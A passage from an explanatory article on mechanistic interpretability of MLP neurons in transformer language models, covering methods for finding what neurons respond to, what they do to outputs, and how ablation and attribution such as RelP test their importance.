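| Previous token | A token containing a comma | Most often in layers 4 to 6 |
| Position in the text | Activation that changes with distance from the start | Concentrated in layers 0 to 2 |
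| Grammar | Negation, plurals, verb forms | Not concentrated in any part of the model |
| Topic, place or language | Medical abstracts, places in Japan, non-English text | Hard to test for automatically, so probably undercounted |

These categories describe the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues selected for being universal. The activations of the other 99 percent typically follow something close to a bell curve, with no sharp division between on and off, so a short list of triggers may not describe these neurons well.

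The figures also come from older models with ungated neurons, so they don't transfer directly to current ones. SiLU, the activation function in most gated neurons, almost never outputs exactly zero, so counting dead neurons in Llama would require choosing a threshold. Even small design changes can matter. The OPT model with 350 million parameters had no dead neurons, and Voita and colleagues point out that it applies normalisation after each layer instead of before it.

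Larger models may also separate triggers that smaller ones combine. Feucht and Bau discuss a suggestion that a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for acronyms, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. A test for capitals in general would not distinguish these neurons.

### Finding triggers from the weights

A later method needs hardly any text. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, used it to study the first layer of GPT-2 Small, an older model, and found hundreds of neurons that respond to the topic or style of the surrounding text.

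Six of the attention heads in that layer spread their attention over a wide stretch of earlier text, and the particular words only modestly affect how they distribute it. Their combined effect on a neuron's input is therefore close to a weighted sum of separate contributions from each earlier token. For a given current token, these contributions can be calculated from the model's weights, except for a scaling factor for each head that depends on the surrounding text. Gibson found that these factors were fairly stable from text to text, so he measured them on one "calibration text" and used the same values everywhere.

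One can then rank the whole vocabulary by how much each token raises or lowers a neuron's input. For neuron 704, the tokens that raise the input most include "UK", "favour", "Labour" and "BBC", and those that lower it most include "favor", "color", "Texas" and "gotten". The neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English by adding up small pieces of evidence from across the text. Other neurons add up evidence for astronomy, religion and program code in the same way.

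Neuron 704 was not active on the calibration text, so its apparent meaning can't be an accident of that text. Gibson also compared the estimated contributions with the real ones on 1,000 randomly chosen web texts, and the median correlation for the neurons he had selected was 0.95.

So far the method works only for the first layer, where the input still consists of token and position embeddings. It is also much harder to apply to models that encode position by rotating vectors inside the attention layer, as the Llama models do. For most neurons in current models, researchers still depend on collections of text.

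### The BERT illusion

The choice of text collection can determine what a neuron appears to mean. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this with BERT, a 2018 Google model that processes a whole sentence at once instead of predicting the next token. The study used 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

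Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each of three text collections. On Quora, its highest-ranked sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering dataset, they began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940", and described an event. In the novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. A researcher with only one of these collections could have described the neuron confidently and had no reason to doubt the description.

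To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked two annotators to look for patterns in each set of ten sentences. A set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in the same space, or random sentences. The annotators knew which source the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-ranked or random.

| Type of set | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
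|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns were mostly real, since annotators rarely agreed on one in random sentences. But the patterns usually changed with the source of the sentences, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern was no evidence that a neuron was special.

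Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. The first is that the collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. A linear classifier could predict with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from. The highest-ranked sentences in each collection therefore come from different regions, even if they activate the neuron to a similar degree.

Sentences that are close together in the space also tend to resemble each other. If a neuron's top ten Quora sentences come from one cluster of questions about songs, a reader will see a pattern, even though moving further in the neuron's direction wouldn't generally lead to more questions about songs. A few unusual sentences made this worse. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. But the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most unusual 10 percent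 of the Quora sentences.

The third reason is that people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

The result applies only partly to the neurons in an MLP layer. In this study, a "neuron" was one entry of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a marker at the start of the sentence. That vector belongs to the residual stream, and there is less reason to treat its individual entries as special than there is for MLP neurons. But the problem with narrow collections could affect any unit, and a list of top sentences doesn't show whether it has occurred.

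The obvious remedy is to repeat the search on several collections, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend. Choi and colleagues instead mixed conversations and web pages. When sources are mixed, if one produces the highest activations, its examples can fill the whole list and hide what the neuron responds to elsewhere. Separate lists would show what the neuron responds to in each source.

### What the highest activations leave out

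Even with a broad collection of text, the top-activating examples show only a neuron's strongest activations. Suppose a neuron's activation is about 9 on 200 tokens about chess and about 2 on 400,000 tokens of legal text. The top 16 passages will all be about chess, even though the neuron is active on 2,000 times as many legal tokens and its activations on them add up to more than 400 times as much. The description "fires on chess" would be true but would leave out most of the neuron's activity.

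*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found evidence of such divisions in a Llama model by measuring how strongly each neuron responded to news articles on different subjects. For the neurons most relevant to the task, the activations for each subject formed roughly a bell curve, and the curves had different centres and limited overlap. Example texts from different parts of the range also differed in subject. Those from the top would mainly be about the subject with the highest centre. But for the least relevant neurons, the curves overlapped heavily, so the size of the activation was a poor guide to the subject.

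Lower activations can matter to the model's behaviour too. Choi and colleagues sometimes found that a behaviour they were studying depended on neurons activating well below their maximum. They say their descriptions might not cover such cases, because they wrote and scored the descriptions mainly on top-activating examples.

It helps to sample passages from a neuron's whole activation range. Miller and Neo did something similar when they sorted the activations of the " an" neuron into narrow bins. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each BERT neuron's range into five equal groups of sentences and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Within a single collection, between 23 and 30 percent of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only 1.9 percent showed one in all four collections. Chance would almost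 never produce a trend in all four, so some directions do seem to have a consistent meaning, but far fewer than a single collection suggests.

Some tools now take passages from several parts of a neuron's activation range. In their review of earlier software, Gerstner and Schütze describe a viewer from OpenAI that shows passages from the top 0.1 percent and the bottom half, among other parts. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the internal units of language models, includes a method for scoring descriptions that uses active passages from different parts of the range.

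### Sorting gated neurons by sign

With gated neurons, even separate lists for positive and negative activations can hide a pattern. The activation is positive when the gate and up readings are both positive or both negative. It can be large when both are positive, but is usually small when both are negative, because SiLU never goes below about −0.28. The top of the positive list will therefore mostly contain cases in which both readings are positive.

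GLUScope, a tool Gerstner and Schütze released in February 2026, makes a separate list for each combination and shows how often it occurs. Their main example is neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B. They already knew from its output weights that it is connected with the word "again", but they did not know when it fires.

| Gate reading | Up reading | Activation | What the top passages have in common |
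|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive, up to 3.48 | No obvious pattern |
| Positive | Negative | Negative, down to −5.12 | The next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "later" |
| Negative | Positive | Negative | No obvious pattern |
| Negative | Negative | Positive, up to 1.58 | "again" is the next word or a plausible one |

The last combination occurs on 17 percent of tokens and has the clearest pattern. For example, the neuron often fires this way on "once", as in "once again". An ordinary list of the highest activations would have shown "door" and the end of "volcanoes", which have nothing obvious in common. A reader might have concluded from it that the neuron's positive side had no meaning.

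Gerstner and Schütze knew which word to look for, which makes a pattern easier to see. Their example also covers only one neuron, and they don't estimate how often the four lists reveal something that two would miss. The website shows only a few selected neurons, though anyone can use the published code to add more. The tool doesn't directly support mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the largest current models.

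### Changing one word at a time

Even a carefully chosen list of passages shows only what tends to accompany a high activation. Texts on the same topic also share vocabulary, tone and format, so a reader can't tell which of these the neuron responds to. Changing one word and running the model again can help separate these possibilities. With the coast neuron, one could replace "east coast" with "west coast" in the sentence about beer. If the activation stayed high, the word "east" would not be the trigger.

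Gibson used a similar substitution to check his estimates. For each neuron, he chose one text that he expected to activate it and a control text that he did not. At each position, he replaced the current token with "the" and left the rest of the text unchanged. Since the current token was always the same, any difference between the two texts had to come from the context. The test also showed that the method's estimates for a neuron that responds to religious texts were consistently too low on the Bible, because the Bible has an unusual proportion of common words such as "the" and "of".

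A comparison also needs a baseline. *Calibrated concept profiles* gives the example of looking for neurons that respond to a for loop, an instruction in program code that repeats a step. The paper measures how each neuron behaves on ordinary code, separately for each kind of position. Without this baseline, a neuron that is active at the start of every line could seem to respond to loops.

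## What does a neuron do to the model's output when it fires?

What a neuron does when it fires depends on its output weights, which researchers can study without running the model.

### MLP layers as memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed thinking of an MLP layer as a memory in which each entry has a key and a value. A neuron's input weights are the key, which matches a pattern in the text so far. Its output weights are the value, which favours tokens that are likely to follow that pattern. The layer compares the current vector x with every key and adds up the values, each multiplied by the neuron's activation:

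MLP(x) = f(k₁ · x) v₁ + f(k₂ · x) v₂ + …

This is the earlier formula for an ungated neuron, without the biases and with new names: k for w_in, v for w_out and f for the activation function. Researchers still describe MLP layers this way, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

If the picture is right, a neuron's value should give a high score to the token that follows the passages matching its key. Geva and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer model of Wikipedia text. For each neuron, they took the passage with the highest activation and checked whether the next token was the one the neuron's value scored highest. In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never matched. From layer 11, the match rate rose to as much as 3.5 percent, compared with 0.0004 percent for a random guess. The test was strict because it required one exact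 token out of about 270,000. One neuron's value scored "each" highest, and "each" came next in 68 percent of that neuron's top 50 passages, including "But when bees and wasps resemble".

A neuron's value is usually one of many small contributions to the prediction. The comparison with a memory is loose in this respect, because looking something up usually returns one entry, while a typical passage activated between 10 and 50 percent of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68 percent of cases, the top token for the layer as a whole was not the top token for any single neuron.

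### Reading a token list

To see what a neuron favours, we project its output weights onto the vocabulary. This means calculating the neuron's congruence, the dot product that linked neuron 892 of GPT-2 Large to " an", with every token:

score(t) = w_out · unembedding(t)

Sorting the vocabulary by score puts the tokens the neuron raises most at the top and those it lowers most at the bottom. A larger activation increases all the effects in proportion but doesn't change the order. A negative activation reverses the order, so the tokens at the bottom of a gated neuron's list are the ones it promotes when its activation is negative.

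Shabalin and Piotrowski give an example from Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Neuron 7312 in layer 41 activates strongly on "apologies" and "apology". The top of its list reads "apologize", "apology", "apologies", "apologizing" and "apologized", so its positive side is easy to describe. The bottom contains "érm", "Pension" and some strings with backslashes. These have nothing obvious in common, so the list doesn't make clear what the neuron does at negative polarity.

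Most lists are less tidy than the top of this one. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), Geva, Caciularu and colleagues had graduate students look for patterns shared by at least four of the top 30 tokens for each of 120 neurons in the smallest GPT-2. One list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi", and another consisted of words like "which", "whose" and "whom". The students could assign 37 percent of the neurons' top tokens to a concept, compared with 16 percent for random vectors.

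The 37 percent is probably too low, because many tokens are rare words or fragments that are hard to recognise without context. But the 16 percent suggests that people can find a few related words in almost any list. A whole layer's output was harder to interpret than a single neuron's. Only 12 percent of the layer's top tokens fitted a concept, excluding common function words and punctuation.

A statistic called kurtosis can show which lists are worth reading. It is the average of ((score − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ over the vocabulary, so a few extreme scores can raise it sharply. If the scores of 50,000 tokens follow a bell curve, the kurtosis is 3. Moving 20 of those tokens to 15 standard deviations above the mean raises it to about 20. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* measured the kurtosis of neurons that earlier researchers had linked to a single concept. The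 median for these neurons was higher than the kurtosis of 90 percent of random neurons from the same layers in Llama 2 7B, and of 95 percent in OLMo-7B.

A neuron with low kurtosis may still have a meaning if its list mixes several concepts. The same paper introduces ROTATE, a method for separating them. It searches near the neuron's weight vector for a vector whose token scores have higher kurtosis. It then hides the tokens that stand out most in the new list and repeats the search, 50 times in all. Each resulting vector, called a vocabulary channel, should represent one concept.

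To check this, the researchers inserted a neuron's output weights into a short prompt and had the model continue the text. Removing one channel from the weights beforehand made that channel's tokens 87 to 90 percent less frequent in the continuations, while removing a different channel made them slightly more frequent. The channels therefore seem separable, although this test doesn't measure the neuron's effect on ordinary text.

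### Raising, lowering and splitting

Gurnee and colleagues used such statistics to sort the neurons of GPT-2 Medium by their effect on predictions. They found many neurons in the later layers that raise the logits of a coherent set of tokens and leave the rest almost unchanged. Others lower the logits of such a set, including one that acts on whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are years in most texts. Both kinds have high kurtosis, but the extreme scores are positive for the first kind and negative for the second.

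Some neurons instead divide the whole vocabulary in two. One raises the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the scores of those that don't, which makes the model more likely to start a new word and less likely to continue the current one. Its effects on the scores have a high variance because it changes the score of almost every token.

Neurons that lower the probability of a set of tokens fire far more often when the next token belongs to that set. Someone looking only at the top-activating examples of the year neuron might therefore wrongly conclude that it predicts years. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons fire when such a token is plausible but not certain. The model often has several neurons that raise the probability of a set and several that lower it, and their combined estimate may be more reliable than any single neuron's.

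Neurons that raise tokens become more common from about the middle of the model, and those that lower tokens outnumber them at the very end. This qualifies the conclusion of Geva and colleagues (2022) that MLP layers work mainly by raising tokens. They examined the ten largest neuron contributions in each layer of a 24-layer GPT-2. When a token took first place and kept it, each of these contributions added 1.3 to its logit on average. When the leading token fell sharply in the ranking, each contribution still added 0.1 to its logit on average, so the token fell mainly because others rose. But Geva and colleagues counted a token as taking first place only if it did so before the last layer, which may be why they saw less lowering.

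### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Gurnee and colleagues also noticed a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium that had very large weights but hardly affected any token's score. This was puzzling because training penalises large weights, so they should stay large only if they are useful, and no later layer could use this neuron's output.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explained how such neurons work. They call them entropy neurons, because they change the entropy of the prediction, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over the tokens. The effect has three steps:

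1. The neuron adds a long vector to the residual stream, in a direction that barely affects any logit. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions among its 768 dimensions.
2. The final normalisation divides the residual vector by a measure of its size. The added vector makes the divisor larger, so everything else in the residual vector shrinks.
3. All logits move closer together. The probabilities become more even, while the order of the tokens stays almost the same.

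Suppose the residual vector has length 3 and gives two tokens logits of 5 and 2. The first token is then e³, or about 20, times as likely as the second. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it, which increases the total length to 5. Normalisation then scales the logits to three-fifths of their original values, 3 and 1.2, so the first token is only about six times as likely as the second.

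Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing a neuron's activation with its average and measuring how much the model's prediction error changed. They then repeated the test while keeping the divisor in the final normalisation at its original value. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 random neurons in the last layer, but it made the effect of six entropy neurons much smaller, and in some cases nearly eliminated it. They also found entropy neurons in several other models, including Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

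Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, provide further evidence by fine-tuning GPT-2 models so that the normalisation steps always divide by a fixed number. The models predicted text almost as well as before, but their entropy neurons no longer had an effect.

Entropy neurons seem to hedge against confident mistakes. Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small slightly increases the model's error when its prediction is right, but greatly reduces it when the model is confidently wrong. In one text, the model confidently but wrongly predicted that "Mes" would continue as "Mesotherapy", and the neuron reduced the error. The neuron is also active when text repeats, which usually makes the model very confident. When Stolfo and colleagues kept the neuron's activation from rising during the repetition, the entropy of the model's output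 fell by up to 70 percent.

Other neurons change the model's confidence by raising or lowering the logits of tokens according to how common the tokens are. As neuron 417 in layer 23 of Pythia 410M activates more strongly, the model's predictions move closer to the overall token frequencies and become less confident. The neuron does this by lowering the logits of common tokens and raising those of rare ones, because the model tends to predict common tokens even more often than they occur. A reader who looked only at the tokens this neuron raises most would see rare ones and might dismiss them as noise.

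| Effect | What the token scores look like |
|---|---|
| Raises a set of tokens | A few scores far above the rest |
| Lowers a set of tokens | A few scores far below the rest |
| Splits the vocabulary | Most scores clearly positive or negative |
| Changes confidence through normalisation | All scores close to zero despite large output weights |
| Shifts predictions towards or away from common tokens | Scores that rise or fall with a token's frequency |

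### Strengthening or removing what the neuron detects

Comparing a neuron's output weights with its input weights shows how its effect relates to its trigger. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

The invented ungated neuron from earlier had w_in = (0.5, −0.5, 1) and w_out = (0, 1, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −0.87. It fired because the dot product of w_in and the input vector was 2.5. After the neuron adds its output to that vector, the dot product is about −0.4, so the neuron has removed the pattern it detected. If the similarity had been close to 1, the neuron would have strengthened the pattern.

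Gerstner and Schütze call these two effects depletion and enrichment. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, so they compare both with the output weights and distinguish six classes:

| Up weights compared with output weights | Gate weights parallel or opposite to output weights | Gate weights perpendicular to output weights |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
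| Opposite direction | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Perpendicular | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

They count two vectors as aligned if their cosine similarity is above 0.5 or below −0.5. These thresholds are far from perfect alignment but well beyond chance, since two random vectors in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream usually have a similarity within 0.03 of zero.

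A conditional enrichment neuron strengthens what its up weights detect, but only when its gate is open. One such neuron in OLMo-7B promotes "well" when the residual stream already points towards that word. It activates most strongly on "Oh", in a text that continues with "Oh, well".

Despite its name, a depletion neuron can also raise a token. One conditional depletion neuron detects that "these" is absent from the model's current guesses while words like "today" and "nowadays" are present. It then promotes "these", which fits because "these days" has a similar meaning. In terms of the weights, it removes a "not these" direction.

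In Llama 3.2 3B, about a quarter of all neurons write along a direction that they also read, and in layers 7 to 11 the share is as high as half. More than 80 percent of these neurons are in the conditional enrichment class. In all 12 models that Gerstner and Schütze examined, the typical similarity between up and output weights is positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. In GPT-2, by contrast, depletion occurs mostly in the earlier layers.

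The similarity is rarely close to 1, which suggests that neurons usually add something related to what they detect rather than an exact copy. For example, a neuron might detect "Ireland" and add "Dublin". Gerstner and Schütze think that enrichment neurons collect such related information, and that depletion neurons later remove what the model doesn't need for the next token. They had not yet tested this by removing the neurons, and they chose their detailed examples partly because those neurons were easy to interpret.

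### One input direction for each sign

In most gated neurons, the gate and up weights are nearly perpendicular, yet they often seem to detect the same concept. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking and explain it with a small example. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but both have a similarity of about 0.7 to (1, 1). If the gate weights are (1, 0) and the up weights are (0, 1), both readings are positive only when both coordinates of the input are positive. Those inputs cover a quarter of the plane, so the neuron is more selective than one that uses (1, 0) for both, which would respond to half of it.

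The vector (1, 1) is also the sum of the two weight vectors. A short derivation by Shabalin and Piotrowski shows why a strongly active gated neuron responds to this sum at one polarity and to the difference at the other. Let g be the gate reading and u the up reading. When g is large and positive, SiLU(g) is close to g, so the activation is approximately the product of the two readings:

a ≈ g × u, where g = w_gate · x and u = w_up · x

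Adding a small vector d to the input x changes the activation by approximately

u (w_gate · d) + g (w_up · d)

This equals g (w_up + w_gate) · d if u is close to g, and g (w_up − w_gate) · d if u is close to −g.

A strongly positive activation increases fastest when the input moves along w_up + w_gate, and a strongly negative one becomes more negative fastest when the input moves along w_gate − w_up.

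The two readings don't have to be equal in size. If the gate and up weights are perpendicular and equally long, and one reading is three times the other, the true direction still has a cosine similarity of 0.89 to the sum or difference of the weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked the result on 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, and at high activations the average directions roughly matched the prediction. The result doesn't apply when the gate reading is negative or close to zero, because SiLU isn't close to a straight line there.

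The weights also don't show how often each sign occurs, because that depends on which inputs the neuron receives. The "again" neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B has gate and up weights with a similarity of about 0.72. If residual vectors pointed in random directions, the two readings would have the same sign about three-quarters of the time, so most activations would be positive. But when Gerstner and Schütze ran the model on text, the gate reading was positive and the up reading negative on 67.7 percent of tokens, which made most activations negative.

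### When token lists mislead

Interpreting a neuron by its token list assumes that the neuron's output reaches the final layer unchanged. This is a reasonable approximation near the end of the model, but earlier neurons write into a vector that many later layers read and modify. Geva and colleagues suggested that the early layers of their Wikipedia model might not use the same directions for tokens as the output does. This would explain why the top token for a neuron in those layers so rarely matched the next token.

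Some early neurons have readable lists. In the 2022 study, the students found concepts in every layer of GPT-2. But an early neuron with a list of drinks doesn't necessarily make the model predict "coffee" next. It may provide information about drinks for later layers to use.

A neuron can also have an effect that no token list would show. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 Medium that switch attention heads on or off. A head distributes a fixed total of attention over the earlier tokens, and the first token usually contributes very little to the head's output. When neuron 3594 in layer 4 fires, one head in the next layer attends more to the first token, which makes the head's output smaller. To find such neurons, researchers have to compare the neurons' output weights with the weights of the attention heads instead of with the unembedding.

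The final normalisation can also distort estimates of a neuron's effect. Researchers usually estimate a component's direct effect on a logit by treating the normalisation's divisor as fixed, although removing the component would change it. Baroni and colleagues found that this estimate was off by an average of 49 percent of the true effect for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. The error disappeared in their models with a fixed divisor. Holding the divisor fixed made no significant difference for the random neurons that Stolfo and colleagues tested, so the error is probably smaller for most individual neurons. But for entropy neurons, the estimate misses most of the effect.

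## How can one show that a neuron matters to the model's behaviour?

A neuron can fire strongly on a passage without affecting the model's prediction. Its output weights may be small, or may raise the scores of all the likely answers equally. Later layers may cancel what it adds, or other neurons may add the same thing.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, found that neurons that fire strongly can have little effect on the model's answer. They gave BERT 27,738 facts with the answer left blank, as in "The capital of Ireland is __". For each fact, they picked about four neurons by how strongly they fired, and about four others by their estimated effect on the correct answer. Setting the neurons picked by estimated effect to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29 percent on average, compared with only 1.5 percent for those picked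 by firing strength.

The neurons with the strongest activations fired on almost anything, averaging 2.47 on sentences about the fact and 2.24 on random text. The neurons that affected the answer averaged only 0.49 on sentences about the fact, but close to zero on random text.

### Removing or scaling a neuron

To test whether the model relies on a neuron, researchers usually change its activation in one of three ways:

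- zero ablation: a → 0
- mean ablation: a → the average of a over a collection of text
- steering: a → α · a, for a chosen factor α

Zero ablation is the simplest method, but zero may be an unusual value for the neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is about 3 on nearly all text and 3.2 on the passage being studied. Setting it to zero mostly removes a constant that later layers have adapted to in training, so the model may make mistakes unrelated to the passage. Mean ablation replaces 3.2 with 3, so it removes only what is specific to the passage. However, the result depends on the text used for the average. If we averaged the activation of neuron 892 of GPT-2 Large only over places where " an" comes next, mean ablation would change very little.

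Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, point out another problem. They gave models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that were otherwise identical, and had the models judge each one. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. What helps the model tell them apart is the difference between the two values, not their distance from zero. Ahmad and colleagues therefore express any replacement value v as a dose:

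λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

Here a is the activation on the current statement, a′ is the activation on the other statement in the pair, and m is the midpoint between them. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 sets it to m, and −1 sets it to a′.

In this example, zero ablation gives the true statement a dose of 2(3 − 0)/(2 − 4) = −3 and the false statement a dose of +3. In both cases, the neuron now signals "false" three times as strongly as it normally does on the false statement. The same ablation therefore works against the right answer on the true statement and in favour of it on the false one. Mean ablation gives a dose close to zero on average if the collection is balanced, but individual pairs can still receive large doses.

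Steering multiplies a neuron's activation by a chosen factor to show how the output changes as the activation gradually rises or falls. A factor of 0 is the same as zero ablation, and a negative factor reverses the activation's sign. Multiplying has no effect if the activation is already zero, and large factors can produce values that never occur on ordinary text. Successful steering shows that a neuron can control the output, but the model may not normally rely on it to do so.

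### When other components make up for the loss

A small effect from ablation is only weak evidence that a neuron is unimportant. If either of two neurons is enough to produce an answer, removing one does not change the answer, and only removing both shows that they matter.

Other parts of the model may also respond to the removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers removed one attention layer, another had a larger effect and partly compensated. This makes it hard to say which layer is responsible for the output, the one that contributes to it in the intact model or the one that compensates for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for single attention heads on ordinary text. The compensation was imperfect and noisy, so researchers can't simply correct their measurements for it.

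Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this compensation isn't a reaction to damage. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they found a neuron, number 11065 in layer 18, whose output weights raise the logits of "true" and "yes" and lower that of "false". Replacing its activation with the one from the opposite statement reduced the model's total preference for the right verdicts from 7.78 to 3.67 logits, so the neuron accounted for about 53 percent of that preference.

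A neuron in layer 23 slightly opposed the right verdict in the intact model. As the researchers pushed neuron 11065 further towards the opposite verdict, the later neuron's contribution rose from −0.10 to +0.25. Within the normal range of activations, such contributions followed a nearly straight line:

contribution = c + γλ

A straight line with a negative slope γ suggests that the later neuron was already counteracting the first neuron before the damage, and that it does so less as the first neuron's signal shrinks. If the later neuron only switched on after the damage, its contribution would stay flat and then rise suddenly.

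Suppose a neuron adds 4 to a logit difference and causes a later neuron to subtract 1.5. Ablating the first neuron also removes the subtraction, so the logit difference falls by only 2.5. The ablation correctly measures the first neuron's total effect but understates its direct effect.

Ahmad and colleagues studied 81 units, including both neurons and parts of attention layers, in four models. Of these, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of the 68 worked against the main neurons. That share may be quite different elsewhere, because the researchers chose units whose output weights involved words for truth or falsehood and tested little besides true-or-false verdicts.

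### Estimating many ablations at once

Ablating the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, at each token of a ten-token question, would take more than four million runs. Attribution methods instead estimate these effects from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an activation changed very slightly. A single backward pass, the procedure also used in training, calculates the gradients for every neuron.

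Let m be the output of interest, such as a logit difference. The simplest estimate is:

score = a × ∂m/∂a

This estimates how much m would fall if the activation were set to zero. To estimate the effect of activation patching instead, researchers replace a with the difference between its values on the two prompts.

The estimate is exact only if m changes linearly with the activation. Suppose m rises one-for-one with the activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. At an activation of 4, the gradient is zero, so the score is zero, even though setting the activation to zero would lower m by 1.

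Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along the way from zero to the actual activation:

score = a × ∫₀¹ m′(αa) dα

Here m′(αa) is the gradient when the activation is α times its actual value. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first quarter of the way from zero to the actual activation and 0 for the rest. Its average is 0.25, and multiplying by the activation, 4, gives the correct answer of 1. For a single neuron, the integral always equals the effect of zero ablation.

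In practice, researchers compute the gradient at only a limited number of points. With ten evenly spaced points, the example gives 0.8 instead of 1. Each point needs another backward pass, and running a separate set of passes for every neuron would save no computation over ablation. Researchers therefore have to move many neurons along the path together, which makes the scores less exact.

RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, and Arora and colleagues developed it at about the same time. The model first processes the text as usual. For the backward pass, RelP then treats some quantities as constants:

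| Part of the model | What RelP changes |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | Holds the divisor fixed |
| SiLU(g), which equals g × σ(g) | Holds σ(g) fixed |
| Attention | Holds fixed how much each position draws on the others |
| Gate reading × up reading | Halves the gradient |

The formula is otherwise the same as before:

score = a × ∂m_frozen/∂a

The first three changes turn curved relationships into straight lines. A straight line has the same slope everywhere, so measuring the gradient once gives the same number as averaging it over ten points, and RelP therefore needs less compute.

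The last change corrects for double counting. If the gate reading is 2 and the up reading is 3, their product is 6. Multiplying each reading by its gradient gives 2 × 3 for the gate and 3 × 2 for the up reading, or 12 in total. Halving the gradients brings the total back to 6.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both kinds of estimate with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts about who gave an object to whom. For the outputs of MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, the plain gradient method's scores had a correlation of 0.006 with the effects measured by patching, while RelP's had a correlation of 0.956. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. Arora and colleagues ran a benchmark on Llama 3.1 in which the units were whole attention heads and MLP layers, and RelP tied with the best plain gradient method on average.

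RelP holds the divisor in the final normalisation fixed, so it should miss most of the effect of entropy neurons, which work by changing that divisor. It also holds the attention pattern fixed, so it should miss the effect of neurons that switch attention heads on or off. RelP scores are best used to choose which neurons to ablate or steer in the real model.

### Finding the neurons behind a state capital

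Miller and Neo found neuron 892 by patching the neurons of one layer of GPT-2 Large on a single pair of prompts. Arora and colleagues used RelP to search all the layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They wanted to know how the model answers questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where it must first identify the state, Texas, and then its capital, Austin.

For this question, they used the sum of the five highest next-token logits as the output to explain. They kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5 percent of this sum, apart from 12 that they excluded by hand. This left 257 neurons. Using automatically generated descriptions, they then picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

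| Group | Neurons | Example of what a neuron responds to or promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | The word "is" in statements about state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

The researchers multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4 and checked whether the model's top answer changed. It did for every group except "State", and the new answers fitted the groups' supposed roles. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state.

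These groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different model using learned features. The agreement is encouraging, but Arora and colleagues already knew of those groups when they chose their neurons by hand. They also selected a single steering factor for each group. The experiment shows that small groups of neurons can control each step of the answer, but not that the model's computation naturally divides into these six groups. It also leaves the other 234 neurons unexplained.

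This objection applies less to the steering of L23/N8079− described earlier, because it covered all 50 questions in the dataset. This neuron had the highest score in the "Say a capital" group, and scaling it could change most of the answers from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

This suggests that the model first gets from the city to the state and then, in a separate step, from the state to the capital. The neuron matters for questions about many states, so it more likely influences whether the model names a capital at all than which one it names, and it probably doesn't store the capitals.

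### Twenty-eight neurons that add

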